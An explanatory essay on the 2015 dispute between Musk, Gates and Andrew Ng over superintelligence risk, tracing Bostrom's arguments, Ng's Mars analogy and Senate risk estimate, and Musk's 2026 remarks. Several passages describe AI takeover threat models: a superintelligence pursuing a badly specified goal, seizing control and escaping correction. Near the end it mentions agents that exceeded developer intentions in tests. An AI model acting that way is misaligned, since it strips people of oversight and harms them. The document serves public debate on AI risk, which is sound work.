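# Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the Mars analogy: a dispute over taking superintelligence seriously

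## What Musk and Gates said in March 2015

In March 2015 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) before an audience in Boao, a town on the Chinese island of Hainan. Robin Li, the chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed them. Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, had recently compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Musk rejected this Mars analogy, and Gates sided with him.

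The disagreement with Ng was practical. Nobody in 2015 knew how to build a machine as capable as a person, let alone a more capable one. Ng saw no productive way to work on the dangers of such machines yet, while Musk and Gates thought the work should already be under way. Years later Musk and Gates disagreed with each other about the danger, which has made it easy to mistake who agreed with whom in 2015.

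*Human-level AI* is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. Many researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A *superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI safety* is research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm a system could cause by pursuing a goal nobody intended. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

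A *fast takeoff*, also called a "hard takeoff", is a rise from human-level AI to superintelligence so quick that people have little time to react. Someone who expects a slow rise can reasonably plan to deal with the dangers once human-level machines exist and researchers can study them, but that plan isn't reasonable for someone who expects a fast one, because by then it may be too late.

### The book both men recommended

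Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in the summer of 2014. Musk and Gates both recommended it, and what they said at Boao closely resembles its argument.

Bostrom begins with the advantages software would have over a brain. Its owners could copy it, edit it, and give it more memory or processors. Following Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, he suggests that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. On that scale, all humans fall within a short range, which a steadily improving machine might cross quickly. Bostrom thinks people should take a fast or moderate takeoff seriously, though he does not rule out a slow one.

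Bostrom then turns to control. He worries that people might give a superintelligence a well-meant goal but lose part of its meaning when they translate it into terms a machine could use. The Fiscal Times (2015) retold one of his examples, in which people ask a machine to make humans smile. A human researcher would picture a robot that tells jokes, but the machine might find it more efficient to paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a fixed grin. This could happen without malice or malfunction, because the machine's makers left out something so obvious to them that they never thought to write it down. If the machine were much cleverer than its makers, they might be unable to correct it afterwards, and Bostrom argues that it could take over the world to achieve its goal.

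Bostrom had no superintelligence to examine, so all of these arguments are about what is possible. A reader could accept every step and still think superintelligence was centuries away, and many people in the field thought something similar. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, observed that those who dismissed the problem tended to work in AI themselves. Many prominent researchers found his basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and moral dilemmas, at a time when AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

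### Musk in 2014, Gates in January 2015

Musk had been warning about AI for nearly a year before Boao. Emerj, a site that covers AI in business, searched for his original statements. The earliest it found, from April 2014, was half a joke about the *Terminator* films. In June he told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field. When the presenters asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he did not know.

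Musk's tone hardened in August, a month after Bostrom's book came out in Britain. He recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that it looked increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is not needed after that. At a *Vanity Fair* conference in early October, Musk gave his own version of Bostrom's smile example, in which a superintelligence told to get rid of spam email might work out that the best way is to get rid of humans.

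On 24 October 2014, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk made a widely remembered remark: "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared this to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but fails. He also called AI "our biggest existential threat", a phrase that had reached university teaching material by the time of *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017). The press paid much less attention to another remark from the talk, that he was inclined to want some national and international regulatory oversight so that nobody did "something very foolish". A writer for Emerj thought this remark a better guide to Musk's attitude, and it is also more useful because it proposes something to do.

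Musk also talked about settling Mars during the MIT appearance, according to the Oxford Martin School's copy of a news report, *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*. He said that sending one mission would be "cool" but would not change humanity's future. Musk already had plans for Mars, then, when Ng used it as his example of a place too remote to worry about.

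Gates spoke up later and more mildly. *Bill Gates: problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*, a forum post, reproduces part of an interview he gave on 21 January 2015, in which he described two threats. The first was that AI might replace workers faster than society could adjust. He did not expect this to be dramatic within ten years but thought it might be within twenty or thirty. The second, further off, was "strong AI" that controls resources and has goals that conflict with human ones. He said both deserved study and put himself nearer to "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" than to Google's (Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had written a well-known warning about new technologies in 2000). But he also said he was certainly not among those who wanted to stop or slow AI.

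A week later, on 28 January, Gates took questions from the public on Reddit. One user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates ignored the part about encryption, as Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) noted with regret. On the threat, he wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected that machines would first do many jobs for us without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but that a few decades later the intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk "and some others", and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

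Gates's paragraph is fairly calm and sets out a long timetable, and *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* rightly describes him as more circumspect than Musk. Much of the coverage was more dramatic. *Popular Science* welcomed him to the "A.I. panic of 2015". Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans* quoted him as being "super concerned about artificial intelligence", which changes his meaning by moving the word "super". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) quoted him correctly and treated his position as the same as Musk's, essentially a plea for great care.

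Eric Horvitz, who led research at Gates's old company, Microsoft, did not share Gates's view. That same week he addressed the fear that people would lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, and The Robot Report quoted him as saying, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected people to be "very proactive" in how they used AI systems. But in the Business Insider interview, Gates mentioned that Horvitz, like Musk, had given money for research into the subject. Gates added that he would be very interested to spend time with people who thought they knew how to avoid the problem, which suggests that he did not think he knew himself.

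### The exchange at Boao

The Boao Forum for Asia is a yearly conference of politicians and business leaders. Li's session with Musk and Gates, "Dialogue: Technology & Innovation for a Sustainable Future", took place over breakfast on Sunday 29 March 2015, though some accounts say 28 March. Liu (2015) reported on it on the 29th in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, and Weintraub (2015) gave the same date in *Baidu CEO Robin Li interviews Bill Gates and Elon Musk*, posted with a recording two days later. The earlier date may come from American time zones, where it was still Saturday evening.

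The three men spent most of the conversation on topics other than superintelligence. They discussed starting companies, philanthropy, self-driving cars and the merits of government by technical experts, according to 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015). Asked how he managed several companies at once, Musk said he would not recommend it. AI came up about seventeen minutes into the recording, and Li heard Musk's views before Gates's.

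The discussion followed two remarks from the preceding months, Musk's about the demon and Ng's about Mars. The arrangement was slightly awkward because Ng worked for the man asking the questions but was not one of the three on stage. Ng's reason for the comparison was roughly that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. Members of the forum LessWrong had been examining that reason since early March in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI).

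Musk thought the comparison was wrong, and pointed out that he knew something about Mars. He expected a hard takeoff, in which AI's abilities would shoot far past the human level at about the moment they reached it. If that is right, the Mars analogy fails because it assumes there will be time to respond. Settlers would need generations to fill a planet, so anybody could see the crowding coming and do something about it. A hard takeoff would leave no such interval. Musk's objection depends on this expectation, which, according to Emerj, many AI researchers did not share, though some respected thinkers had considered it.

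Musk proposed replacing the Mars analogy with a comparison to nuclear research and "its potential for a very dangerous weapon". *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, gives the passage at length. "Releasing the energy is easy; containing that energy safely is very difficult," he said. He concluded that AI research should emphasise safety, and that people should put "vastly more effort" into safety than into advancing AI. He said AI might turn out good or bad, and could be catastrophically bad if there were "the equivalent to a nuclear meltdown".

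Ng's Mars analogy suggests a danger that won't arise until people arrive. Musk's comparison, whether or not AI really resembles nuclear energy, suggests one that researchers create by succeeding, since they must then contain the energy they release. Many people who thought Bostrom overwrought would have agreed that AI needs some safety research, but Musk wanted safety to receive far more effort than all the work on making AI better.

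He stressed that he was "not against the advancement of AI", but said people should be extremely careful.

Gates joined in a little over two minutes after the subject came up and said he took the risk as seriously as Musk did. He told the audience that he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book, then explained step by step, in his own terms, why he expected a fast takeoff. This explanation was the most substantial thing either man contributed that morning.

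He started with the brain, saying that evolution has given humans a general-purpose learning algorithm, a single procedure that turns experience into knowledge of any kind. But that algorithm runs on "an extremely slow computer", he said, pointing at his own head. The computer has very little memory and cannot send data directly to other computers, so people have to use "this funny mouth thing". Each new one that people build has to start over, without even knowing how to walk.

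Gates said nobody had yet got the same algorithm to work in software. If somebody did, the machine would not have the brain's limits that he had just listed. It would therefore be superhuman "almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon", and its builders might never notice the moment when it was only as good as a person. It would also have plenty to learn from, because people had spent years putting their knowledge on the internet and had, he said, "essentially been building the content base for the superintelligence".

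The point about starting over seems solid, because a child has to learn to walk from nothing, whereas anyone can copy a trained program along with everything it has learned. That advantage would exist even if the machine learned no faster than a child. The point about slowness is less certain. A single brain cell is very slow next to a transistor, but the brain runs billions of cells at once, so a machine that did the same work might at first be slower than a person. The weakest point is probably the idea of an "algorithm", which Gates spoke of as if it were one thing that researchers either have or do not have. If they found it in pieces over years, each piece would yield a machine that was better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and people would have time to notice the progress.

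Gates also did not say when this would happen, only how quickly the last stage would go once somebody had the algorithm. This is consistent with what he had written on Reddit two months earlier, when he expected decades to pass before the intelligence was strong enough to worry about. The sudden jump would come after those decades, once somebody had discovered the algorithm. A person who holds both views worries about a danger that is probably far away but may come with little warning, which may explain why Gates could sound relaxed in January and exasperated in March.

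Gates was exasperated by the end. He said he really started to disagree with people when they called AI no problem, and asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

### Who disagreed with whom

Musk and Gates agreed about AI at Boao in 2015. China Daily (2015) reported this on the day of the session, and ten days later the physicist Max Tegmark wrote the same thing on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group he had co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, was also pleased that Gates had called the institute's new research programme on beneficial AI, which Musk was funding, "absolutely fantastic". By 2023 the two men could be presented as opponents. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says A.I. is ‘quite dangerous technology’*, contrasted Musk's warning with Gates's statement that "there's no threat".

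Tegmark, CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which relayed the recommendation of his book, all had a stake in this. They worked on risks like this one, and an endorsement from Gates was valuable to them. But their account matches both the newspaper's and the one in Emerj's *All Bill Gates’ Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, which set out to separate hype from what Gates verifiably said. The newspaper is less reliable than they are on the wording. Its quotations read as though someone had translated them into Chinese and back, and in one of them Gates praises Musk for investing in "the development of AI", when the money was for making AI safe.

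The agreement also lasted into 2016. When Gates returned to Reddit that March, the World Economic Forum covered it in *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016), under a headline in which he agreed with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking about AI.

Musk and Gates still differed, though nobody at Boao seems to have pressed them on it. Musk wanted far more effort to go into safety than into progress, and had already raised the idea of regulation. Gates had said in January that he did not want to slow AI down. The two positions are compatible if spending on safety rises sharply and everything else stays the same, but following Musk's proportions literally would have meant moving a great many researchers off improving AI. Later in the session, Li talked about China Brain, a large national project to advance AI.

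Accounts of the dispute tend to leave out Andrew Ng, the man Musk and Gates were both arguing with. When the *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom quoted Ng's Mars remark that November, it attributed it only to "another leading researcher". Ng willingly made the comparison under his own name. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted, he applied it to "evil superintelligence" and added: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

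## Andrew Ng's case for leaving the problem until later

Andrew Ng had worked much more closely with AI than Musk or Gates had. He had taught machine learning at Stanford University and helped create Google Brain. As Harris (2015) recounted in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, that project set off wide interest in deep learning in 2012, when its software taught itself to recognise cats in YouTube videos. Deep learning trains large networks of simple computing units on a great deal of data. Ng's doubts about superintelligence did not come from a low opinion of AI, which he expected to transform almost every industry, as electricity had.

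### How the Mars analogy changed

Ng first used the Mars analogy to explain his own choice of work. In an interview for the news site Fusion, he said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Robohub (2015) reposted the interview on 27 February 2015, and it is still available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. Ng granted that centuries from now Mars might be crowded and polluted, people might be dying there, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now."

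Ng's description of the threat kept changing after that. The blog post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023) quoted another version from 2015 to tease him. That version referred to "a race of killer robots" in the far future and "a big difference between intelligence and sentience". In his Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng wrote of "AI evil superintelligence". At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he spoke of "killer robots", according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). In a talk at Stanford's business school, he spoke of "evil AI killer robots" and said he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient" (Lynch, 2017).

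Superintelligence is a matter of ability, evil is a matter of motive, and sentience is the capacity to feel or experience anything. A killer robot might have none of the three, and even a fairly stupid machine can pick out a target and fire at it. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) contrasts Ng's remark with an open letter in which 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Anyone who read the Mars analogy there would think Ng was putting off concern about autonomous weapons for centuries, but the Fusion interviewer had asked him about machines wiping out the human race.

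The other change is in whom the argument applies to. In February 2015 Ng said that he himself did not work on the problem. From the Quora answer on, he compared worrying about it to worrying about Mars, which applies to everybody. A field can reasonably leave a question to a few specialists while most people work on other things, but if worrying about it is absurd, the specialists are wasting their time too. Ng doesn't seem to have settled how far he meant the comparison to go. At the 2016 conference he said he did not object to people "starting committees to study this", so long as he did not have to be on one.

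### The argument in five premises

Ng never laid out his argument step by step, but his remarks between 2015 and 2017 supply the parts.

1. Superhuman AI is very far off. Ng told Fusion that some AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands, and added "I don't know".
2. No realistic path leads there from present methods. He said he saw none from the software that he and his colleagues were writing.
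3. Nobody can do anything useful about it yet. In his words, "I don't know how to productively work on that."
4. Waiting costs little. Blumenthal and colleagues quoted his plainest wording of this: "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out."
5. Present harms deserve the attention instead, above all the loss of jobs.

Ng's case depends mostly on the claim that nobody can do anything useful yet. If that is true, an early start gains nothing, and it hardly matters whether superintelligence is thirty years away or three hundred. Even on LessWrong, where many members took the danger seriously, Ng got some credit for this. One commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* had looked into the issue and still thought his remark accurate, in the ordinary sense of "productive". Another listed the usual disputes over how soon such machines will come, whether a very intelligent machine could have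 just any goal, and whether films have misled people. The commenter noted that none of these addressed Ng's objection that he saw no fruitful open problem.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a sceptical talk from October 2016, opens with a story that helps to explain Ng's objection. As American physicists prepared to test the atomic bomb in 1945, somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos analysed the question and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody in 2015 had comparable laws for superintelligence, or a design to apply them to. A safety researcher would have had to guess what the machine was like before guessing at its dangers, and could have spent a career on a kind of machine that nobody ever built. The results of the people who started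 early can show whether they wasted their time.

The claim that waiting does little harm is weaker, because it holds only if there is warning before the danger arrives. Musk and Gates both expected a hard takeoff, a very rapid jump to superintelligence, and Ng gave no real answer to that possibility in his remarks from these years.

Ng's "hundreds of years" is probably better read as a way of saying that he could see nothing coming than as a forecast. In the Quora answer he wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, but that "none of us can predict when there will be one". Such a breakthrough might take three centuries, or it might happen next year. A LessWrong commenter described the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, in similar terms. The commenter said its members did not claim to know that superintelligence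 was coming soon, only that uncertainty about the date should stop people from feeling sure they had enough time.

Ng took the threat to jobs seriously. He told Fusion that smart machines might displace workers in all kinds of fields much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. At the 2016 conference he expected this to begin within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income, a living wage paid by the government. He doubted that the United States was ready for one, so he thought that paying people to study might work better. In his later Stanford talk he criticised his own industry, saying, in Lynch's account, that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" the loss of jobs and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it.

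This gives Ng a moral argument as well as a practical one, since the people who talked about distant robots were often the ones whose products would put others out of work. But the moral argument counts against safety research only if the two concerns compete. Ng thought they did, and wrote on Quora that fear of killer AI was already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", though he gave no example. Gates thought both deserved study.

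### Supervised learning

The best support for Ng's doubts about present methods was technical. He told Harris in September 2015 that almost all the economic value of AI came from one technique, supervised learning. An engineer collects many paired examples, which Ng called X and Y. X and Y might be an email and the label "spam" or "not spam", an audio clip and its transcript, or a customer's account and whether the customer bought something. The software adjusts itself until it can predict Y from X, then predicts Y for new cases.

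A spam filter built this way can be extremely good and still be useless for anything else. More examples make it better at spotting spam but don't teach it to want anything or to plan. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning" and gave it as one reason why talk of superintelligence was overblown. People also learn by noticing things in the world that nobody has labelled for them. Computers had only rudimentary ways of doing that, which researchers call unsupervised learning.

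In the Fusion interview, Ng gave the example of programs that translated between English and Chinese. They had processed nearly every text that existed in both languages, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that the human learning algorithm must be very different, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

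At Boao a month later, Gates also started from the premise that the necessary algorithm had not been discovered. Ng inferred that human-level AI was a long way off, while Gates inferred that the last stage would be sudden, and both can be right. They disagreed less about the state of the technology in 2015 than about how to prepare for a discovery whose timing nobody could predict.

Ng also pointed out a gap in his own account. He told Harris that much of the progress in machine learning came from more computing power and more data, an opinion he described as unpopular in academia. He compared AI to a rocket, with big computers as the engine and data as the fuel. Supervised learning runs short of data because people have to label it. But Ng wrote on Quora that unlabelled data is far more plentiful, so a method that could use it would remove the limit. Large language models later did roughly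 this by learning to predict the next word of ordinary text, where the next word serves as the label.

Ng described AI accurately as it was in 2015, but there was a hint of change even at the 2016 conference. The night before he spoke, Google's program AlphaGo had won its first game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Higginbotham counted the methods behind that win among the kinds of learning still to come, which should be "even more powerful" than supervised learning.

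### Evil, sentience and competence

Ng's remarks about sentience support his case much less. He told Fusion that computers were becoming more intelligent, which was useful, but that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". Even if no machine ever feels anything, Bostrom's worry would still apply, because the machine in his smile example needs only a badly chosen goal and great skill at reaching it, just as a chess program can win without feeling anything. The danger Bostrom described therefore depends on intelligence rather than sentience, and Ng himself said that machine intelligence was growing.

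Several people on LessWrong made this point in March 2015. One called the phrase "turning evil" the critical mistake, because AI goes wrong when it departs from what its makers intended. By that standard, the danger was no further off than a self-driving car that swerves into a group of people to avoid a dog. Someone else objected that a car crash is very different from a machine taking over the world. Every technology causes accidents, they argued, and some people got burnt when fire was new, but that did not make fire the most pressing threat to humanity. Someone replied that fire does not improve its own functioning.

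The exchange about fire is closer to the main disagreement than anything said about evil. Ng's advice to wait is sensible if AI is dangerous in the way that cars and fires are, because engineers can then deal with each fault as it turns up. But they might not get a second attempt with a machine that could improve itself or stop people from correcting it.

Ng's technical reply to the worry about competence was that a spam filter isn't competent at anything that could threaten humanity. When the Fusion interviewer asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in forty years, he spoke instead about human-level AI and the new ideas it would require. The interviewer remarked that he had not answered the question. Ng hadn't given a date, but the question he addressed mattered more.

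### LeCun and other researchers

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, agreed with Ng that human-level AI was not near. According to a commenter's notes on a recorded talk, in the same LessWrong thread, he also agreed with Musk that there would be important issues once it was near. He thought people should discuss these issues but not act on them yet, because there was some risk, but less than the public believed. His position was milder than Ng's, since he treated discussion as worthwhile, while the Mars analogy makes it seem faintly ridiculous. His reason is a little odd, though, because the public's overestimate of the risk calls for better information and has no bearing on whether researchers should start work. In an interview from the same period, he said some dangers were so far off that people could only write science fiction about them, but he refused to say "never" because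 technology was advancing at an accelerating pace.

Ng had told Fusion that "those of us shipping AI technology" saw no path to evil machines, but others who built the technology were more worried. Splinter noted that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another well-known AI researcher, believed that machines would surpass people and would probably be indifferent to them, if not hostile, according to a LessWrong member's summary of his online answers to questions.

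J. Mark Bishop, a British AI researcher, answered Stephen Hawking's warnings in a chapter titled *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He argued that Hawking was wrong to fear machines that make humanity redundant. He thought computers would never match all human mental abilities, which goes further than anything Ng said. But he agreed with Hawking that the widespread use of autonomous machines was an existential danger, and he had weapons in mind. If Bishop is right, Ng could be correct about how limited the machines are and still be wrong about when to worry.

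### Which premises Ng still defends

Ng eventually stopped talking about evil and began to answer the argument about badly chosen goals. On 6 December 2023 he took part in a U.S. Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) reported that he had spoken with many of the leading people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. "I just don't get it," he wrote. He saw no plausible path to extinction, and he thought most of the arguments came down to "it could happen". He said he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

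He then tried to estimate the risk over the next hundred years by listing the steps a catastrophe would need and multiplying their probabilities. First, one of the world's top AI systems would have to pick a goal that involves wiping out humanity, for instance because somebody had asked it to reduce carbon emissions. Ng gave this less than 1 chance in 1,000, since the systems of 2023 had already learned that people wanted them to obey laws and do no harm. Next, the other leading systems would have to fail to notice and stop it, which he gave less than 1 chance in 100. Finally, the rogue system would need a way to kill everyone, perhaps by manipulating people into using nuclear weapons, and he put the chance of this below 1 in 100 too.

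$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

At that rate, he worked out, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before AI ended it.

Ng offered this as an illustration of a method and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. The middle step is probably the most doubtful. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Companies train their leading systems in similar ways, so a flaw that turned one of them rogue might well be present in the others. If the chance that the others fail to stop it is 1 in 2 rather than 1 in 100, the total rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000. That is still small, but it depends heavily on guesses and covers only one route to disaster. Thubron reports in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* that after the forum Ng also tried to persuade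 ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed. This was a fair test of ChatGPT, but the people he disagreed with were mostly worried about much more capable systems.

Ng did abandon one of the five premises in his Senate statement. In 2015 he had not known how to work on the problem productively. In 2023 he asked Congress to fund government agencies to list the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, including by "taking over", and estimate the odds of each. He still thought the world would get some warning, at least about biological weapons. He expected drug companies to be using AI to produce numerous cures, which people would notice, before terrorists could use it to make dangerous organisms cheaply.

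His timeline has also shortened. *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), Qoshe's copy of a magazine article from March of that year, gives his current estimate in its title. The comparison with 2015 isn't exact, because "hundreds of years" referred to AI turning evil and "decades" refers to human-level AI. Still, "decades" is roughly what Gates said on Reddit in 2015 when he explained why he was concerned.

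Others now defend the claim about present methods more flatly than Ng does. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will solve the remaining problems by programming better versions of themselves. Newport dismissed this as an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea is that old, but its age doesn't show that it is wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Ng cited in his Senate statement, made a broader case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species.

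Ng's most consistent argument is that fear of superintelligence draws attention away from real problems, though he has changed his mind about what those problems are. His main example used to be lost jobs, but in 2026 he wrote that there would be no AI "jobpocalypse". This doesn't quite contradict his earlier warnings, since many people can lose their jobs without the job market collapsing. In his Senate statement he pointed to unsafe medical devices, unfair lending software and disinformation.

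SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that in October 2023 Ng also accused large technology companies of creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Musk replied that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from a startup in a garage. Ng told the Senate that big companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. On 17 September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was again promoting them to win publicity and shape regulation.

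Some companies may well want such rules, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The accusation also fits the events of 2026 poorly. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) traced that wave of warnings to a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused former employers of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic would be unlikely to seek that kind of publicity. Constantin's outlet found that people were imitating one another rather than running a coordinated campaign. Constantin also noted that the European Union's AI Act names loss of control in the same paragraph as the risks Ng wants regulators to put first, so legislators there did not feel they had to choose between them.

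In a short letter introducing the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch, at the end of October 2026, Ng wrote that AI's power gave his community "real problems to solve", and that people had long used fear-mongering to get publicity or sway investors and politicians. The lead article in *Halloween 2026* (2026) described AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, that had gone beyond their developers' intentions during tests. It opposed a pause in AI development and called for better software engineering and safety practices, "especially for models still in testing".

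## Musk's case for putting safety first, and what he argues now

Musk argued in 2015 that the danger would arrive without warning, whereas Ng could advise waiting because he expected there to be some. Musk expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI almost at once, and thought it could be catastrophic and harder to control than to create. He therefore wanted far more effort to go into safety than into AI progress, even if AI arrived later as a result.

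### Why Musk wanted more safety than progress

The argument for putting far more work into safety than into development, rather than just doing some of each, depends on both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of control. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers will need twenty years to build a human-level machine and thirty to learn how to control a superintelligent one. If the first machine then takes decades to become superintelligent, they can finish learning while it is still manageable. If it becomes superintelligent almost immediately, in a hard takeoff, they face ten years with something they cannot control. They can close that gap by working harder on control or by building more slowly, and moving people from building to control does both.

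Musk's easiest premise to grant is that superintelligence could be catastrophic, because he claimed only that this was possible. His argument did not require disaster to be likely or superintelligence to be near. If superintelligence were far off, the problem would be less urgent, since later researchers could still change the proportions, but the gap would remain.

The claim that control is harder than creation is more open to doubt. Musk supported it mainly by comparing AI to nuclear energy, but there is also a case for it that doesn't rely on the comparison. A team can find out whether its machine is capable by giving it tasks. To know that they control it, they would have to know how it behaves in situations nobody has tried, including some in which it is cleverer than the people checking. But some kinds of control seem to improve with ability. A machine that understands language well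 is less likely to misread an instruction in the way Bostrom feared, though it could understand what people want without pursuing it.

Musk also relied on two unstated assumptions. One is that safety researchers could do something useful before superintelligence existed, which Ng denied. The other is that somebody could persuade companies and governments to spend proportionally more on safety and, if necessary, to slow down. Musk seems to have taken the second assumption for granted at Boao, but in 2026 he mostly denied it.

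### From OpenAI to xAI

In December 2015, nine months after Boao, Musk helped found OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In July 2026, he again explained why, saying in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that he wanted a counterweight to Google, which then had "more or less a monopoly on AI".

A counterweight addresses who owns AI but does little about Musk's other worry, that nobody could control a superintelligence. By his own reasoning, a second team trying to build one would make that problem worse unless the team put most of its effort into safety.

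Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. OpenAI later became a business, which he still resents, and a group of its staff left to start Anthropic, which he described in the interview with The Economist as the current leader in AI. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he had not intended this.

In March 2023 he supported the most direct attempt so far to slow AI down, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories were to use the pause to agree on safety rules that independent experts would oversee. If they refused to pause, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter turned Musk's Boao argument into a request and stated the delay openly, but no major laboratory stopped training such systems.

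Musk did not pause either. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced it that July. The pause would have had little effect on xAI, which had no system close to GPT-4. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him of the letter in 2026, he played down his part, saying he was one of about 500 people who signed. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, and Musk was one of the few who owned an AI company.

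Minton Beddoes also reminded Musk that the year before, on a podcast with Senator Ted Cruz, he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Ng's illustrative calculation for the Senate had come to less than one in ten million, so Musk's figure was at least a million times higher. The gap partly reflects their different methods, since Ng multiplied the probabilities of the steps in one particular route to disaster, while Musk gave an overall impression without any working. Still, someone who believes Musk's number has much more reason to want a pause than someone who believes Ng's.

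### The interview of July 2026

Minton Beddoes interviewed Musk at a Tesla factory on Monday 20 July 2026, and The Economist published the conversation that Thursday. She asked him to describe the world in ten years if he succeeded. He guessed that AI would exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in roughly five years, and that it could then do everything better than people, "apart from being human, perhaps". Exceeding that sum is a much higher bar than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because a machine could far exceed the best person at nearly everything and still fall short of eight billion people together.

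Musk thought the most likely result was "an age of amazing abundance", in which robots and AI would produce so much that money would stop mattering by 2036. He acknowledged that a world war might prevent it.

Then she asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely," he said. He expected the gap in intelligence between AI and people to be far larger than the one between people and chimpanzees, and he found it hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge. He said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would control such a machine. He thought the most people could do was try to give it good values, most importantly to seek the truth and be curious.

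Minton Beddoes pointed out that this used to frighten Musk. About ten years earlier, he had told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that, at best, people might end up as the machines' pet Labradors. Musk replied, "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures."

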